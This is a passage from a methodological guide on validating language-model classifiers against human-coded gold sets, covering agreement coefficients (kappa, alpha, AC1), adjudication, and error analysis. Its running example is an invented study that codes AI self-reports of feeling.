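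When a theme needed three of five votes to count, workers who had seen no suggestions assigned 40% of the themes GPT-4 had chosen. Workers who had seen suggestions assigned between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Schroeder and colleagues then compared the same GPT-4 labels with each set of human labels. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was .47 against the independent labels and .79 against the assisted ones.

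The suggestions may have improved some labels, since a model can point out a theme that a reader missed. But the labels are no longer an independent test of the model that suggested them. The suggestions also changed the substantive results, with "basing decisions on data" appearing as a reason for vaccine decisions 4 times in the independent labels and 19 times in the assisted ones. The researchers acknowledge that crowdworkers may be easier to sway than trained coders.

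In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), which describes a method for labelling emotions in Polish texts, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues showed two coders the model's labels and asked them to correct any they disagreed with. The coders had no written definitions because the model's prompt had none. After a first round of 40 texts, the researchers tried blind coding. Agreement fell only slightly, but coding took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts.

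The small drop is some evidence that the model's labels did not sway these two coders much. The final scores are still hard to interpret, because each coder agreed with the model (.818 and .803) a little more than with the other coder (.791). This could mean that the model is good or that both coders relied on its labels. Showing coders the labels also may not save time. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt than those who did not, though they also had an extra question to answer. Even if blind coding took 90 seconds per self-report instead of 60, coding 450 self-reports would take each coder less than four extra hours.

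### Revising labels after seeing the judge's

A gold set can also lose its independence after blind coding. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), Dasu, Kundu and Tan asked language models for code that cannot exist, such as code using an invented software package. A judge sorted the responses into hallucinations, refusals and correct answers. The researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output. They then re-examined every response where they disagreed with the judge, settled on a final label, and reported 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.91.

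Rechecking only the disagreements can only raise agreement or leave it unchanged. Dasu and colleagues report only the comparison with the final labels, so take an invented example in which the first human labels matched the judge's on 118 of the 138 responses, or 86%. If rechecking changed 12 of the other 20 to the judge's label, there would be 130 matches, the number in the published table. Some of the revisions were surely right. But responses that both the judge and the humans had misread were not rechecked, so the procedure corrects only the labeling errors that lower the judge's measured agreement.

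Medical researchers sometimes run a third test only on patients for whom a new test and the reference test disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that this practice, called discrepancy analysis, gives biased estimates and is typically not recommended. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, takes a better approach. It reports its investigation of the conflicting results separately and calculates the test's performance from the original comparison.

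Researchers who validate a classifier can publish its agreement with the blind labels as the main result and add a second figure based on corrected labels. For the corrected figure to be fair, they need to have the coders recheck both the answers on which the coders and the classifier disagreed and a random sample of those on which they agreed, without telling the coders which are which.

### How many coders, and which ones

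Measuring how often careful people disagree requires at least two coders. A third can break most ties, but with three labels available, each coder could still choose a different one.

More coders also make the final label more reliable. If each coder picks the right label 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of three will be right on 94% of answers, and at least three of five on 97%. The real gain will be smaller, since coders tend to make mistakes on the same sentences. Coding 450 answers at a minute each takes 15 hours with two coders, 22.5 with three and 37.5 with five. A sensible compromise is to have two people code everything and a third code the answers on which they differ. The third reading does not favour the classifier, because it depends only on whether the first two coders disagree.

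Coders of self-reports need to read closely and apply a rule even if they dislike it, but they don't need a theory of consciousness. It would help to recruit people with different views about whether AI systems could have feelings, and to record those views before coding starts. Someone who thinks the idea is absurd might treat "something like interest" as a figure of speech, while someone who finds it plausible might treat it as a claim. If coders' labels differ according to these views, the codebook needs a clearer rule.

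People who write the prompt should not code the gold set, and neither should anyone with a stake in the result if other coders are available. Marston and colleagues work for or with an organisation that develops AI coding tools, so they kept their two coders out of the prompt work. Both coders had experience with humanitarian interviews.

### What adjudication hides

In one study, coders disagreed on the main need in eight of 150 interviews (5.3%). A lead researcher adjudicated these cases by reading both coders' reasons and choosing the final label. Most gold sets need a step like this because a test requires one reference label per answer.

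The final label doesn't show how close the decision was. An answer that all five coders called "affirms" gets the same label as one that only three of them did. The level of agreement required can also change the results considerably. Schroeder and colleagues found that the unassisted workers assigned 40% of GPT-4's themes when three votes out of five were enough, but only 24% when a theme needed four votes and 8% when it needed all five.

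Adjudication can also move labels mostly one way. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts blind and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went in the same direction, apparently because one expert had spotted a contradiction the other missed. Discussion probably improved those labels. But when coders disagree because a text is ambiguous, the same process makes one coder's reading the gold label.

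The weights can greatly increase the effect of an adjudicator's decisions. In the invented study, the coders labelled 15 of the 150 sampled denials "hedges". Suppose ten of those were split decisions that the adjudicator settled as "hedges". If another adjudicator had settled all ten as "denies", the estimated number of hedged answers in the full set would fall from 2,010 to about 1,517, and the classifier's recall would rise from 50% to 66% without any change in its labels.

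Researchers should keep each coder's original label, the adjudicated label and the reason for the adjudicator's choice. They need the original labels to calculate the human baseline, which is how well coders agree with one another before any discussion. They can also report the classifier's recall with and without the answers that coders labelled differently, so that readers can see how much the recall depends on the adjudicator.

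### Why tuning and testing need different answers

Once the labels are final, someone who does not work on the prompt should store them where its developers can't see them. The developers need their own human-coded answers, because they improve the prompt by reading its mistakes. Fang and colleagues improved a prompt for scoring students' goals this way. Their first version reached an agreement of only 0.222 with expert labels on ten conversations. It scored seven of them one point too high, partly because it rewarded goals for being measurable as well as specific. After several revisions, agreement reached 0.894.

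A figure measured on the tuning set does not show how well the prompt will do on new texts. Some revisions fix a general misunderstanding, but others fix only the examples at hand. A rule such as "treat 'draw me in' as a claim of interest" could correct the labels of three answers in the tuning set and none of the remaining thousands.

Choosing the prompt that scores best on a sample also inflates its measured agreement with the coders, even if nobody reads the mistakes. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose ten prompts would each agree with the coders on 85% of all answers. On a sample of 100, some will score higher and some lower by luck. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 90% on average, and the researchers would report a false improvement of five points. Prompts for the same model share many errors, which reduces the bias but does not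 remove it.

Fang and colleagues recommend using 10–20% of the coded texts to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose between the finished candidates, and 20–30% to test the chosen one. For self-reports, this leaves rather few hedged answers for the test. With only 450 randomly drawn answers, the test portion would contain 18 to 27 hedged ones, and a recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 19 to 23 percentage points. It is better to keep all 450 for the test and to code extra answers, collected by running the systems again, for development and selection.

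They should then run the chosen prompt on the test set and report the result, even if it is disappointing. They can use the errors to revise the prompt, but the 450 answers then become tuning data, and they need to test the revised prompt on a new sample with new human labels.

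## Measuring agreement beyond chance

The researchers in the invented study run their finished prompt on the test set, a simple random sample of 400 answers that human coders have labelled. The table shows the human labels in rows and the classifier's labels in columns.

| Human label | Classifier: denies | Classifier: hedges | Classifier: affirms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies | 272 | 6 | 2 | 280 |
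| Hedges | 24 | 40 | 16 | 80 |
| Affirms | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 296 | 50 | 54 | 400 |

The labels match on 272 + 40 + 36 = 348 answers, so raw agreement is 348/400 = 0.87. Whether that is good depends on how often the labels would match if the classifier had not read the answers. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects, exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each observer uses each label.

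### Cohen's kappa

Imagine shuffling the classifier's 400 labels and dealing them out to the answers at random. The coders use "denies" for 70% of answers and the classifier uses it for 74%, so both would give that label to 0.70 × 0.74 = 51.8% of answers by luck. Doing the same for the other two labels gives the expected agreement:

0.70 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.125 + 0.10 × 0.135 = 0.5565.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the classifier covers:

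(0.87 − 0.5565) / (1 − 0.5565) = 0.71.

Shuffled labels would match on about 223 answers. The classifier beat that by 125, and a perfect classifier would have beaten it by 177. A kappa of 0 means the classifier did no better than shuffled labels, and a negative kappa means it did worse.

An approximate standard error for kappa is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 400) / (1 − 0.5565), or 0.038, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.78. This formula treats the expected agreement as known. A fuller formula that allows for its uncertainty gives nearly the same interval, 0.64 to 0.78.

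Readers can calculate expected agreement from raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, mentions a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, which imply an expected agreement of 0.51. Two evenly used labels would produce about the same figure, but with more than two labels it would point to some imbalance. The review attributes such gaps between raw agreement and kappa to one rating category dominating, but a gap of this size is normal and does not show a problem with the data.

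### Two other definitions of chance

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha in terms of disagreement. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. To find the expected disagreement, put all 800 labels from the coders and the classifier into one pool and draw two at random. The pool contains 576 "denies", 130 "hedges" and 94 "affirms", so the two labels would differ with probability

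1 − (576 × 575 + 130 × 129 + 94 × 93) / (800 × 799) = 0.442.

The observed disagreement is 0.13, so alpha is 1 − 0.13/0.442 = 0.71. Alpha pools the coders' and the classifier's labels, while kappa keeps their label frequencies separate. Here the two coefficients differ only in the third decimal place.

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) objects that kappa treats every rating as a possible guess. In Gwet's model, raters label most items with certainty and correctly, and guess only on the rest, choosing each label with equal probability. Only those guesses can produce agreement by chance. Nobody can observe the number of guesses, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the raters spread their labels, reasoning that more guessing would make the spread more even.

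With q labels, the expected agreement for Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, divided by q − 1, where p is a label's average frequency across the raters. In the invented study this is

(0.72 × 0.28 + 0.1625 × 0.8375 + 0.1175 × 0.8825) / 2 = 0.221,

and AC1 is (0.87 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221) = 0.83.

| Coefficient | How chance agreement arises | Expected agreement | Result |
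|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The classifier's labels are shuffled | 0.557 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Both labels come from one pool | 0.558 | 0.71 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Raters guess evenly on some items | 0.221 | 0.83 |

If the researchers had set 0.80 in advance as the minimum agreement for using the classifier, it would fail on kappa and alpha but pass on AC1 with the same labels. It would pass only narrowly, since the 95% interval for AC1 is 0.79 to 0.88.

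Landis and Koch's popular verbal scale for kappa has the same problem. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of .565 ("moderate" on that scale) and an AC1 of .757 ("substantial") for the same diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes applying the bands to AC1 as inappropriate, because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

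None of these definitions describes how a classifier makes mistakes. When it labels 24 hedged answers "denies", it is probably misclassifying a particular kind of sentence rather than shuffling labels or tossing a coin. The choice between coefficients therefore has to depend on how they behave, and AC1 has two properties that make it a poor main result here.

- The useless classifier that labels everything "denies" gets a kappa of 0 and an alpha of −0.13, but an AC1 of 0.65.
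- AC1 depends on how many labels the codebook contains. Adding a fourth label, "refuses to answer", that nobody ever used would raise AC1 from 0.83 to 0.85 and leave kappa and alpha unchanged.

Gwet's evidence for AC1 includes a simulation in which 95% of items belonged to one category and each of two raters guessed on 5% of items. Kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was less than 1% below it. But the simulated raters followed the model behind AC1 exactly, always labelling correctly when they did not guess. The simulation therefore shows that AC1 works for such raters, but not whether people reading hedged answers behave the same way.

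### When one label is rare

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies for whether each text contained a given concept. Two of their tasks had almost the same raw agreement (averaged over pairs of coders) but very different alphas. The first two columns of figures are from the paper, and the other two are calculated from them.

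| Concept | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC1 | How often a second coder also uses the rarer label when one coder does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial issues | 0.900 | 0.372 | 0.88 | 42% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.880 | 0.734 | 0.78 | 82% |

The difference in alpha comes from the label frequencies. Judging from the reported figures, the rarer label made up about 9% of labels for commercial issues and 34% for fiscal policy. Two labels drawn at random would therefore match 84% of the time for commercial issues and 55% of the time for fiscal policy. The observed agreement of 90.0% for commercial issues is not far above that chance level.

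When one label dominates, high raw agreement can go with a low kappa or alpha, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Researchers often treat this as a defect of the coefficients, and AC1 is meant to correct it. By AC1, commercial issues is the more reliable of the two tasks, but the last column supports alpha's opposite ranking. When one coder found a commercial issue in a text, another coder found one there less than half the time, which matters to anyone counting such texts.

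Gwet's example of the paradox has the same weakness. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, is −0.03. Gwet considers this counterintuitive, since one would expect such raters to be reliable. The raters agreed that 118 people were positive, but one rater called two people negative and the other called five different people negative. If the negatives were the affirmations in a self-report study, the raters would not have agreed on any affirmation.

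A table from a lecture in *Annotation Agreement in the LLM Era* (Zhao, 2026) is meant to illustrate the paradox, but it also supports the use of kappa. Raw agreement stays at 82%, while kappa falls from 0.640 when half the texts are positive to 0.066 when 1% are. These figures fit a classifier that labels 82% of positives and 82% of negatives correctly. In 1,000 texts with 10 positives, it would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 178 negatives. The low kappa seems fair, because only about 4% of the classifier's positive labels would be right.

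The better criticism of alpha is that it is unstable when labels are rare. Nakamura and colleagues warn that with 100 texts, changing one label can shift alpha dramatically. Their figures for commercial issues imply that about 26 of 300 labels were positive and that the coders disagreed on about 15 texts. Changing one label could move alpha to between about 0.30 and 0.43. For fiscal policy, the range is only 0.72 to 0.75. Researchers who get a low alpha for a rare label should first look for more examples of that label, because switching to a different coefficient would not add information about the few they have.

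*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, shows how uninformative kappa can be when a category is rare. Gemini-3-Flash, acting as judge, had a kappa with human annotators of 0.85 for one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the negative values to rarity, which is probably part of the explanation. But when both the judge and the humans rarely flag anything, a negative kappa usually means that they never flagged the same case. Either the judge can't recognise these violations or the sample contained too few to tell, and the reported average of 0.30 over four kinds of violation doesn't reveal either possibility.

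Researchers may be tempted to change coefficients after seeing the results. In *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) used four models to score 200 contributions to UK House of Commons debates. Liu had preregistered weighted kappa (explained below) as the main measure and AC1 as a safeguard, but made AC1 the main measure after finding that one score dominated. For respect towards social groups, where about 90% of contributions got the middle score, AC1 ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 and weighted kappa from 0.23 to 0.40.

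Liu discloses the switch to AC1 and reports both measures, so readers can judge its effect. For engagement with counterarguments, the switch made agreement between the human coders look stronger than it was. One coder gave the top score to 47.5% of contributions and the other to 1%. Their AC1 was 0.48, which Liu calls moderate, but their weighted kappa was 0.05. Kappa describes their agreement much better, because they were applying different rules.

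### Partial credit for ordered labels

Kappa and the basic form of alpha count every disagreement equally. If the labels have an order, a near miss may deserve partial credit. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of kappa that gives this credit. In the invented study, if "hedges" is treated as the middle label, 50 of the 52 disagreements are between neighbouring labels. The other two answers went from "denies" to "affirms".

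With linear weights, a disagreement between neighbouring categories counts half as much as one between the two ends of the scale. The observed weighted disagreement is (50 × 0.5 + 2) / 400 = 0.0675 and the value expected from shuffled labels is 0.306, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.0675/0.306 = 0.78. Quadratic weights reduce that half to a quarter and raise weighted kappa to 0.85, so choosing them is another way to get the same table past a cut-off of 0.80.

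Quadratic weights do not always give a higher kappa than linear weights. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights for two annotators who counted the reasons for citations in legal judgments. This happens when disagreements are few but large.

Partial credit makes sense if the study itself treats the labels as points on a scale. DeTure's denial rate counts a hedge as half a denial, so linear weights match each error's effect on the result. This justification doesn't apply to a study that reports the percentage of answers with each label. If the classifier mislabels a hedge as an affirmation, the percentage of affirmations rises as much as if it had mislabeled a denial that way. It is also doubtful that "I can't tell" lies halfway between yes and no.

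Alpha also has an ordinal form, and its weights are easy to overlook. The distance between two labels depends on how often the coders and the classifier used each label. In the invented study, "denies" is so common that it is 353 units from "hedges", while "hedges" is only 112 units from "affirms". Alpha squares these distances, so confusing a hedge with a denial counts about ten times as much as confusing a hedge with an affirmation. Researchers who worry about false claims of feeling would presumably want the second error to count more, so the study's ordinal alpha of 0.83 does not measure the agreement they care about.

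In Krippendorff's worked example, where four observers label 12 items, alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Researchers therefore need to choose how to treat the labels before they see the results.

Agreement doesn't establish that the labels form a scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on questions about hate speech. Alpha for the question about violence was 0.758, but a statistical model of the ratings showed that the answer options did not work as ordered steps, because the threshold for choosing a stronger option was not consistently higher than the threshold for a weaker one. Coders and a classifier might likewise agree closely on "hedges" even if the label covers several unrelated kinds of answer.

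### Several coders and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, while alpha accepts any number of coders. Researchers should avoid putting the human coders and the classifier into a single alpha, because agreement among the humans will hide the classifier's errors. Suppose any two human coders reach 0.85 with each other and the classifier reaches 0.71 with each of them. The combined alpha would be roughly 0.76 with two human coders and roughly 0.80 with five, even though the classifier is no better. Researchers should calculate one alpha for the humans alone and then compare the classifier with each coder or with the final gold labels.

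Alpha also allows for missing labels. It uses every answer that has at least two labels, so a team can divide the coding without everyone reading every answer. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested this in simulations with five or ten raters. Alpha remained accurate even when they deleted half the ratings at random. Fleiss' K, another coefficient for several raters, requires every rater to label every item, and when they dropped the incomplete items, its estimates were off by more than 20%.

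However, coders skip the answers they find hard, and the classifier is likely to disagree with them on those answers, so labels are not missing at random. If half of each kind of disagreement in the invented table had no human label, 26 answers would drop out and alpha would rise from 0.71 to 0.83. Coders should have to choose a label for every answer and mark separately when they are unsure.

### Bootstrap intervals

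No simple formula exists for the uncertainty of alpha, so researchers estimate it by resampling the data, a method called the bootstrap. They draw 400 answers at random from the 400 in the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. They calculate alpha for the new sample and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. The same procedure works for kappa, AC1, recall and precision.

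Each resampled answer has to keep all its labels. Krippendorff's procedure instead resamples pairs of labels and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tried it on simulated samples of 100 items, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Some statistical software uses this procedure, so researchers should check which one theirs uses before trusting its intervals.

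The resampling should follow how the researchers drew the sample. If they drew 150 answers from each of the classifier's labels, they need to resample within those groups and apply the weights every time. If they want their conclusion to cover wordings of the question beyond the 20 they used, they should resample whole wordings with all their answers. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* similarly resamples whole submissions for one of its scores, which keeps labels from the same submission together.

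Resampling can't reveal errors that are missing from the sample. The coders labelled 40 answers "affirms", and the classifier labelled none of them "denies", so that cell will be zero in every bootstrap sample. Zero out of 40 is still compatible with a true rate of about 7% for this error.

### What merging two labels does

Researchers often report a single percentage, such as the share of answers that affirm feeling. They may then merge "hedges" with "denies" and test the classifier on the two labels that remain:

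| Human label | Classifier: does not affirm | Classifier: affirms |
|---|---|---|
| Does not affirm | 342 | 18 |
| Affirms | 4 | 36 |

Raw agreement rises from 0.87 to 0.945, because 30 of the 52 disagreements were between "denies" and "hedges" and no longer count. Expected agreement rises too, from 0.5565 to 0.792, so kappa increases only from 0.71 to 0.74. AC1 reaches 0.93.

The classifier is no better at recognising affirmations than it was before the merge. It correctly labels 36 of the 40 affirmations, a recall of 0.90, but it applies that label to 54 answers, so its precision is only 0.67. It classifies 13.5% of answers as affirming feeling, compared with the coders' 10%. The merged table also doesn't show that 16 of the 18 false affirmations were hedges, which is the most useful information for improving the prompt.

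Merging "hedges" with "affirms" instead gives a raw agreement of 0.92 and a kappa of 0.80. A team that had set a kappa cut-off of 0.80 could therefore reach it just by changing which labels it merged. The merge has to match the claim in the paper. If a paper reports only how many answers deny feeling, the researchers can reasonably test the classifier on "denies" against everything else, provided they decided this beforehand and also publish the three-label table.

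### What a paper should report

The full table of human labels against classifier labels, with raw counts, is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can use it to calculate any agreement coefficient and to test the effect of merging categories, which they can't do with a coefficient alone. If the sample was stratified, the paper also needs to report the number of answers in each stratum and a weighted version of the table.

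The label frequencies come next, for both the test set and all 10,000 answers. In the invented study, the coders used the three labels for 70%, 20% and 10% of the test answers, and the classifier used them for 74%, 12.5% and 13.5%. The classifier therefore labels too few answers as hedges and too many as affirmations, which the raw agreement of 0.87 and the kappa of 0.71 don't show.

Then come recall and precision for each label, with 95% intervals:

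| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Denies | 97% (94 to 99) | 92% (88 to 94) |
| Hedges | 50% (39 to 61) | 80% (67 to 89) |
| Affirms | 90% (77 to 96) | 67% (53 to 78) |

The intervals are wide for the two labels that matter most, and the researchers should say so in the text. They should also check separately how the errors vary with the type of answer.

A single coefficient can hide large differences in agreement when a judge scores several criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), a panel of three models judged how chatbots answered users who showed signs of psychosis. The panel's kappa with the human consensus was .74 overall but ranged from .34 to .97 across criteria.

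Raw agreement and one chance-corrected coefficient, chosen in advance, are still worth reporting as a summary. Kappa is enough for one classifier and one set of gold labels, while alpha is the better choice with several coders or missing labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement, alpha, and kappa for each pair of judges, because one label often dominates in safety tests. Researchers can also report AC1, as long as they don't apply a cut-off meant for kappa to it.

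*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* is a good example to follow. For each of the three judged scores, it reports a table of human labels against the judge's, the number of items, exact agreement, a kappa with its bootstrap interval, and the range of kappas between pairs of human experts. For one ordered score, it also reports that the judge was within one level of the humans on 98.5% of 135 items, which is easier to interpret than the weighted kappa of 0.84.

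The paper should also report the classifier's exact prompt and model version next to these results. Zhao advises treating each prompt variant as a different annotator, so the table describes only the prompt and model version that produced it.

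## Checking whether errors cluster in hedged or unusual answers

The classifier in the invented study disagreed with the coders on 52 of the 400 test answers. This table sorts those errors by the coders' label.

| Human label | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies | 280 | 8 | 3% |
| Hedges | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Affirms | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Hedged answers make up 20% of the sample but account for 40 of the 52 errors. On the other 320 answers the classifier made 12 errors, a rate of 3.75%. The gap between the two rates is about 46 percentage points, with a standard error of

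√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80 + 0.0375 × 0.9625 / 320) = 0.057,

so the 95% interval runs from about 35 to 57 points. Sampling luck can't explain a gap that large. With smaller counts, Fisher's exact test is safer than this formula. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if errors had nothing to do with the label. Researchers who drew a stratified sample need to weight the counts first.

The gap also means that the raw agreement of 0.87 holds only for this mix of answers. On a system that hedged half the time, the same classifier would agree with the coders on only about 73% of answers (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.9625). If a study compares two systems and one hedges more, the labels for that system will be less reliable.

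### Which way the errors go

The classifier labelled 24 of the 40 misread hedges as denials and 16 as affirmations. If each error were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 27% of the time, so these errors don't establish that the classifier leans towards denial.

For a study that reports percentages, it matters more whether errors cancel out. The classifier turned 24 hedges into denials but only 6 denials into hedges. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 times, according to McNemar's test. The classifier also turned 16 hedges into affirmations and 4 affirmations into hedges, and the corresponding probability is about 1%. In total, it moved 40 answers out of the hedged category and only 10 into it, so it counted 50 hedged answers instead of 80.

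The 16 false affirmations are a bigger problem than the 24 false denials because they make up 30% of the 54 answers that the classifier labelled "affirms", whereas the false denials make up only 8% of the 296 it labelled "denies".

The direction of errors matters even more when a study compares systems. Suppose two systems each give 1,000 answers, of which coders would label 200 "hedges" and 100 "affirms". The classifier mislabels 100 hedges from each system, as denials for the first and as affirmations for the second. If it makes no other errors, the first system will appear to affirm feeling in 10% of answers and the second in 20%. The classifier's error rate is the same for both systems, so only a breakdown of errors by direction would show that the difference is false.

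*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. Ten language models answered questions in six languages, and a language-model judge marked the answers right or wrong. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 80.3% of a sample. On two sets of free-text questions it was too strict, with pass rates 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points below the reviewers'. On multiple-choice questions it was too lenient, passing 66.0% of answers when the reviewers passed 37.9%. Its labels on those questions would have shrunk the accuracy gap between English and Hindi from 19.8 points to 3.8. The researchers scored the multiple-choice questions by matching option letters instead, which can't be done with open self-reports.

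Their sampling is worth copying. They drew one answer from every combination of question set, model, question language and requested answer language. The invented study has 200 combinations of system and wording with 50 answers in each, so drawing two from each gives a sample of 400. This guarantees 40 answers per system and 20 per wording. Every answer has the same 4% chance of selection, so the researchers don't need weights.

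Even so, each system would supply only about eight hedged answers, and an error rate of 50% would have a margin of about 35 points. That sample is too small to check ten systems separately, but the researchers can choose the comparison their main claim depends on and code more answers for it. Coding about 250 random answers from each of two systems would yield about fifty hedged answers per system and reduce each margin to about 14 points.

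Regression can use the whole sample to look for features that go with errors, but each human label should have its own regression. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals and analysed present and absent ritual features separately. The choice of model and prompt explained about 4% of the variation in whether a model detected a present feature, but 25% of the variation in whether it correctly left out an absent one. A single regression on "right" and "wrong" would have combined these two effects. With only 40 errors among the hedged answers, the invented study could support perhaps three or four predictors, such as condition, length and type of answer.

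### Answers that need their own check

The three labels are too coarse to explain why the classifier fails, so coders can also record the kind of answer. The examples below are invented, and the likely errors are guesses that would have to be tested against a gold set.

| Type of answer | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Functional language | "There is something like curiosity when a problem is new." | Any label, depending on the weight given to "something like" |
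| Disclaimer, then claim | "As an AI I have no feelings. I do love this sort of puzzle, though." | "Denies", because of the opening |
| Consciousness in general | "Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could feel anything." | "Hedges", though the system hasn't mentioned itself |
| Role-play | "Dear diary, my feet ache from the walk home." | "Affirms" |
| Poetic fragment | "A hum under the words. Waiting." | "Affirms" |
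| Refusal | "I'd rather not discuss that." | "Denies" |
| Non-answer | "Which task do you have in mind?" | Whichever label the classifier falls back on |

Several of these answers neither affirm nor deny anything, so they would count as hedges under a literal reading of the definition. "Which task do you have in mind?" would then get the same label as "I can't tell whether I feel anything". Researchers need a fourth label for answers that don't address the question.

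**Disclaimers and claims.** The problem with mixed answers is easy to see in Šekrst's classifier, which uses keyword patterns instead of a language model. It tries the patterns in a fixed order, and the first match decides the label. Reordering the patterns changed a fifth of the labels. Šekrst's final order puts hedging words such as "perhaps" first and denials such as "I don't" second. "Yes, I enjoy it, perhaps more than anything" would therefore count as a hedge. "I don't know whether I feel anything" would count as a denial, because it contains none of the listed hedging phrases.

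A language-model classifier may give too much weight to the way an answer opens. Researchers can test this by taking 30 answers that contain both a disclaimer and a claim, swapping the two parts, and running the classifier on both versions. If the codebook has no rule about order, the label should rarely change.

Human coders have trouble with mixed statements too. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had language students label sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, judging people's behaviour or evaluating things. In a sentence containing "furious" and "absolutely", one student labelled only the part with "furious" and the other only the part with "absolutely". The researchers recommend that annotators mark the expression that led them to a label. This would work well for self-reports, and the classifier could also quote the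 phrase that decided its label. If the coder marks "I do love" and the classifier quotes "I have no feelings", the codebook needs a rule about which takes precedence.

Functional language is similarly difficult because it only implies the claim. The students disagreed even about "We have knowledge", which one read as plain fact and the other as praise. Imamovic and colleagues also offered a label for ambiguous sentences but found no overlap in the sentences that received it. Coders of self-reports should therefore use "hedges" only when the system expressed doubt, not to record their own doubt about an answer.

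An answer can discuss consciousness at length without saying anything about the system that wrote it. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*. They used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails about projects at the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, for six criteria that members used to judge a project. On a test set of 120 emails, GPT-4o's F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. For each criterion, the researchers then checked 60 emails that had received the label in the full set, and found that between 8% and 54% of the labels were wrong.

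Some of the wrong labels broke an explicit rule in the codebook. Others were on emails that only debated a criterion, for example by asking whether a supposed policy was really a policy. Such emails made up 17% of those checked for compliance with policy. A second run of GPT-4o, instructed to look for these mistakes, caught only 7 of the 12 wrong labels for that criterion. The researchers tightened the coding rule after they noticed emails like these, so some of the labels were wrong only under the later rule.

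The high test scores were misleading partly because the test set contained extra positive cases. In the full set, some criteria appeared in only about 4% or 5% of emails, so a larger share of the positive labels were wrong than in the test set. Affirmations of feeling may be just as rare in some studies. Researchers can check for this problem by drawing 60 answers labelled "affirms" from the full set after the classifier has run, mixing them with other answers, and having coders label them blind. Dunivin and colleagues advise also checking a sample of negatives when the label is common, because a check of positives can't find the cases the classifier missed.

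Šekrst asked the finished version of OLMo 2, a small open model, to write a diary entry as itself. In 24 of 25 entries it described a human day, with details such as a walk by a river or a slight heaviness in the head. Someone who read such an entry without the prompt could reasonably code it as a report of bodily feeling. Coders and the classifier both need the prompt, and they should record whether the system is speaking as itself or as a character. If the experiment varies the role-play instruction, one team can code what the text claims while another codes who is speaking.

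DeTure studied 100 creative-writing prompts that models had chosen after denying that they had preferences. The prompts were full of images such as "the pause between heartbeats". A language model analysed them and described the collection as a vivid portrait of a self. DeTure accepts this reading but thinks a human reader might see only imaginative fiction. If so, people and the model disagree in the same direction about a whole class of texts, and the conclusion depends on accepting the model's reading. Two people could code the 100 prompts in an afternoon to check whether human readers agree with that reading.

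**Refusals and non-answers.** DeTure also used a second model to check 469 of the writing prompts from conversations labelled as denials. The check found that 22.2% were leftovers from the automatic extraction, not real prompts. DeTure checked only the denials, where such leftovers were concentrated, so their share among the other conversations is unknown.

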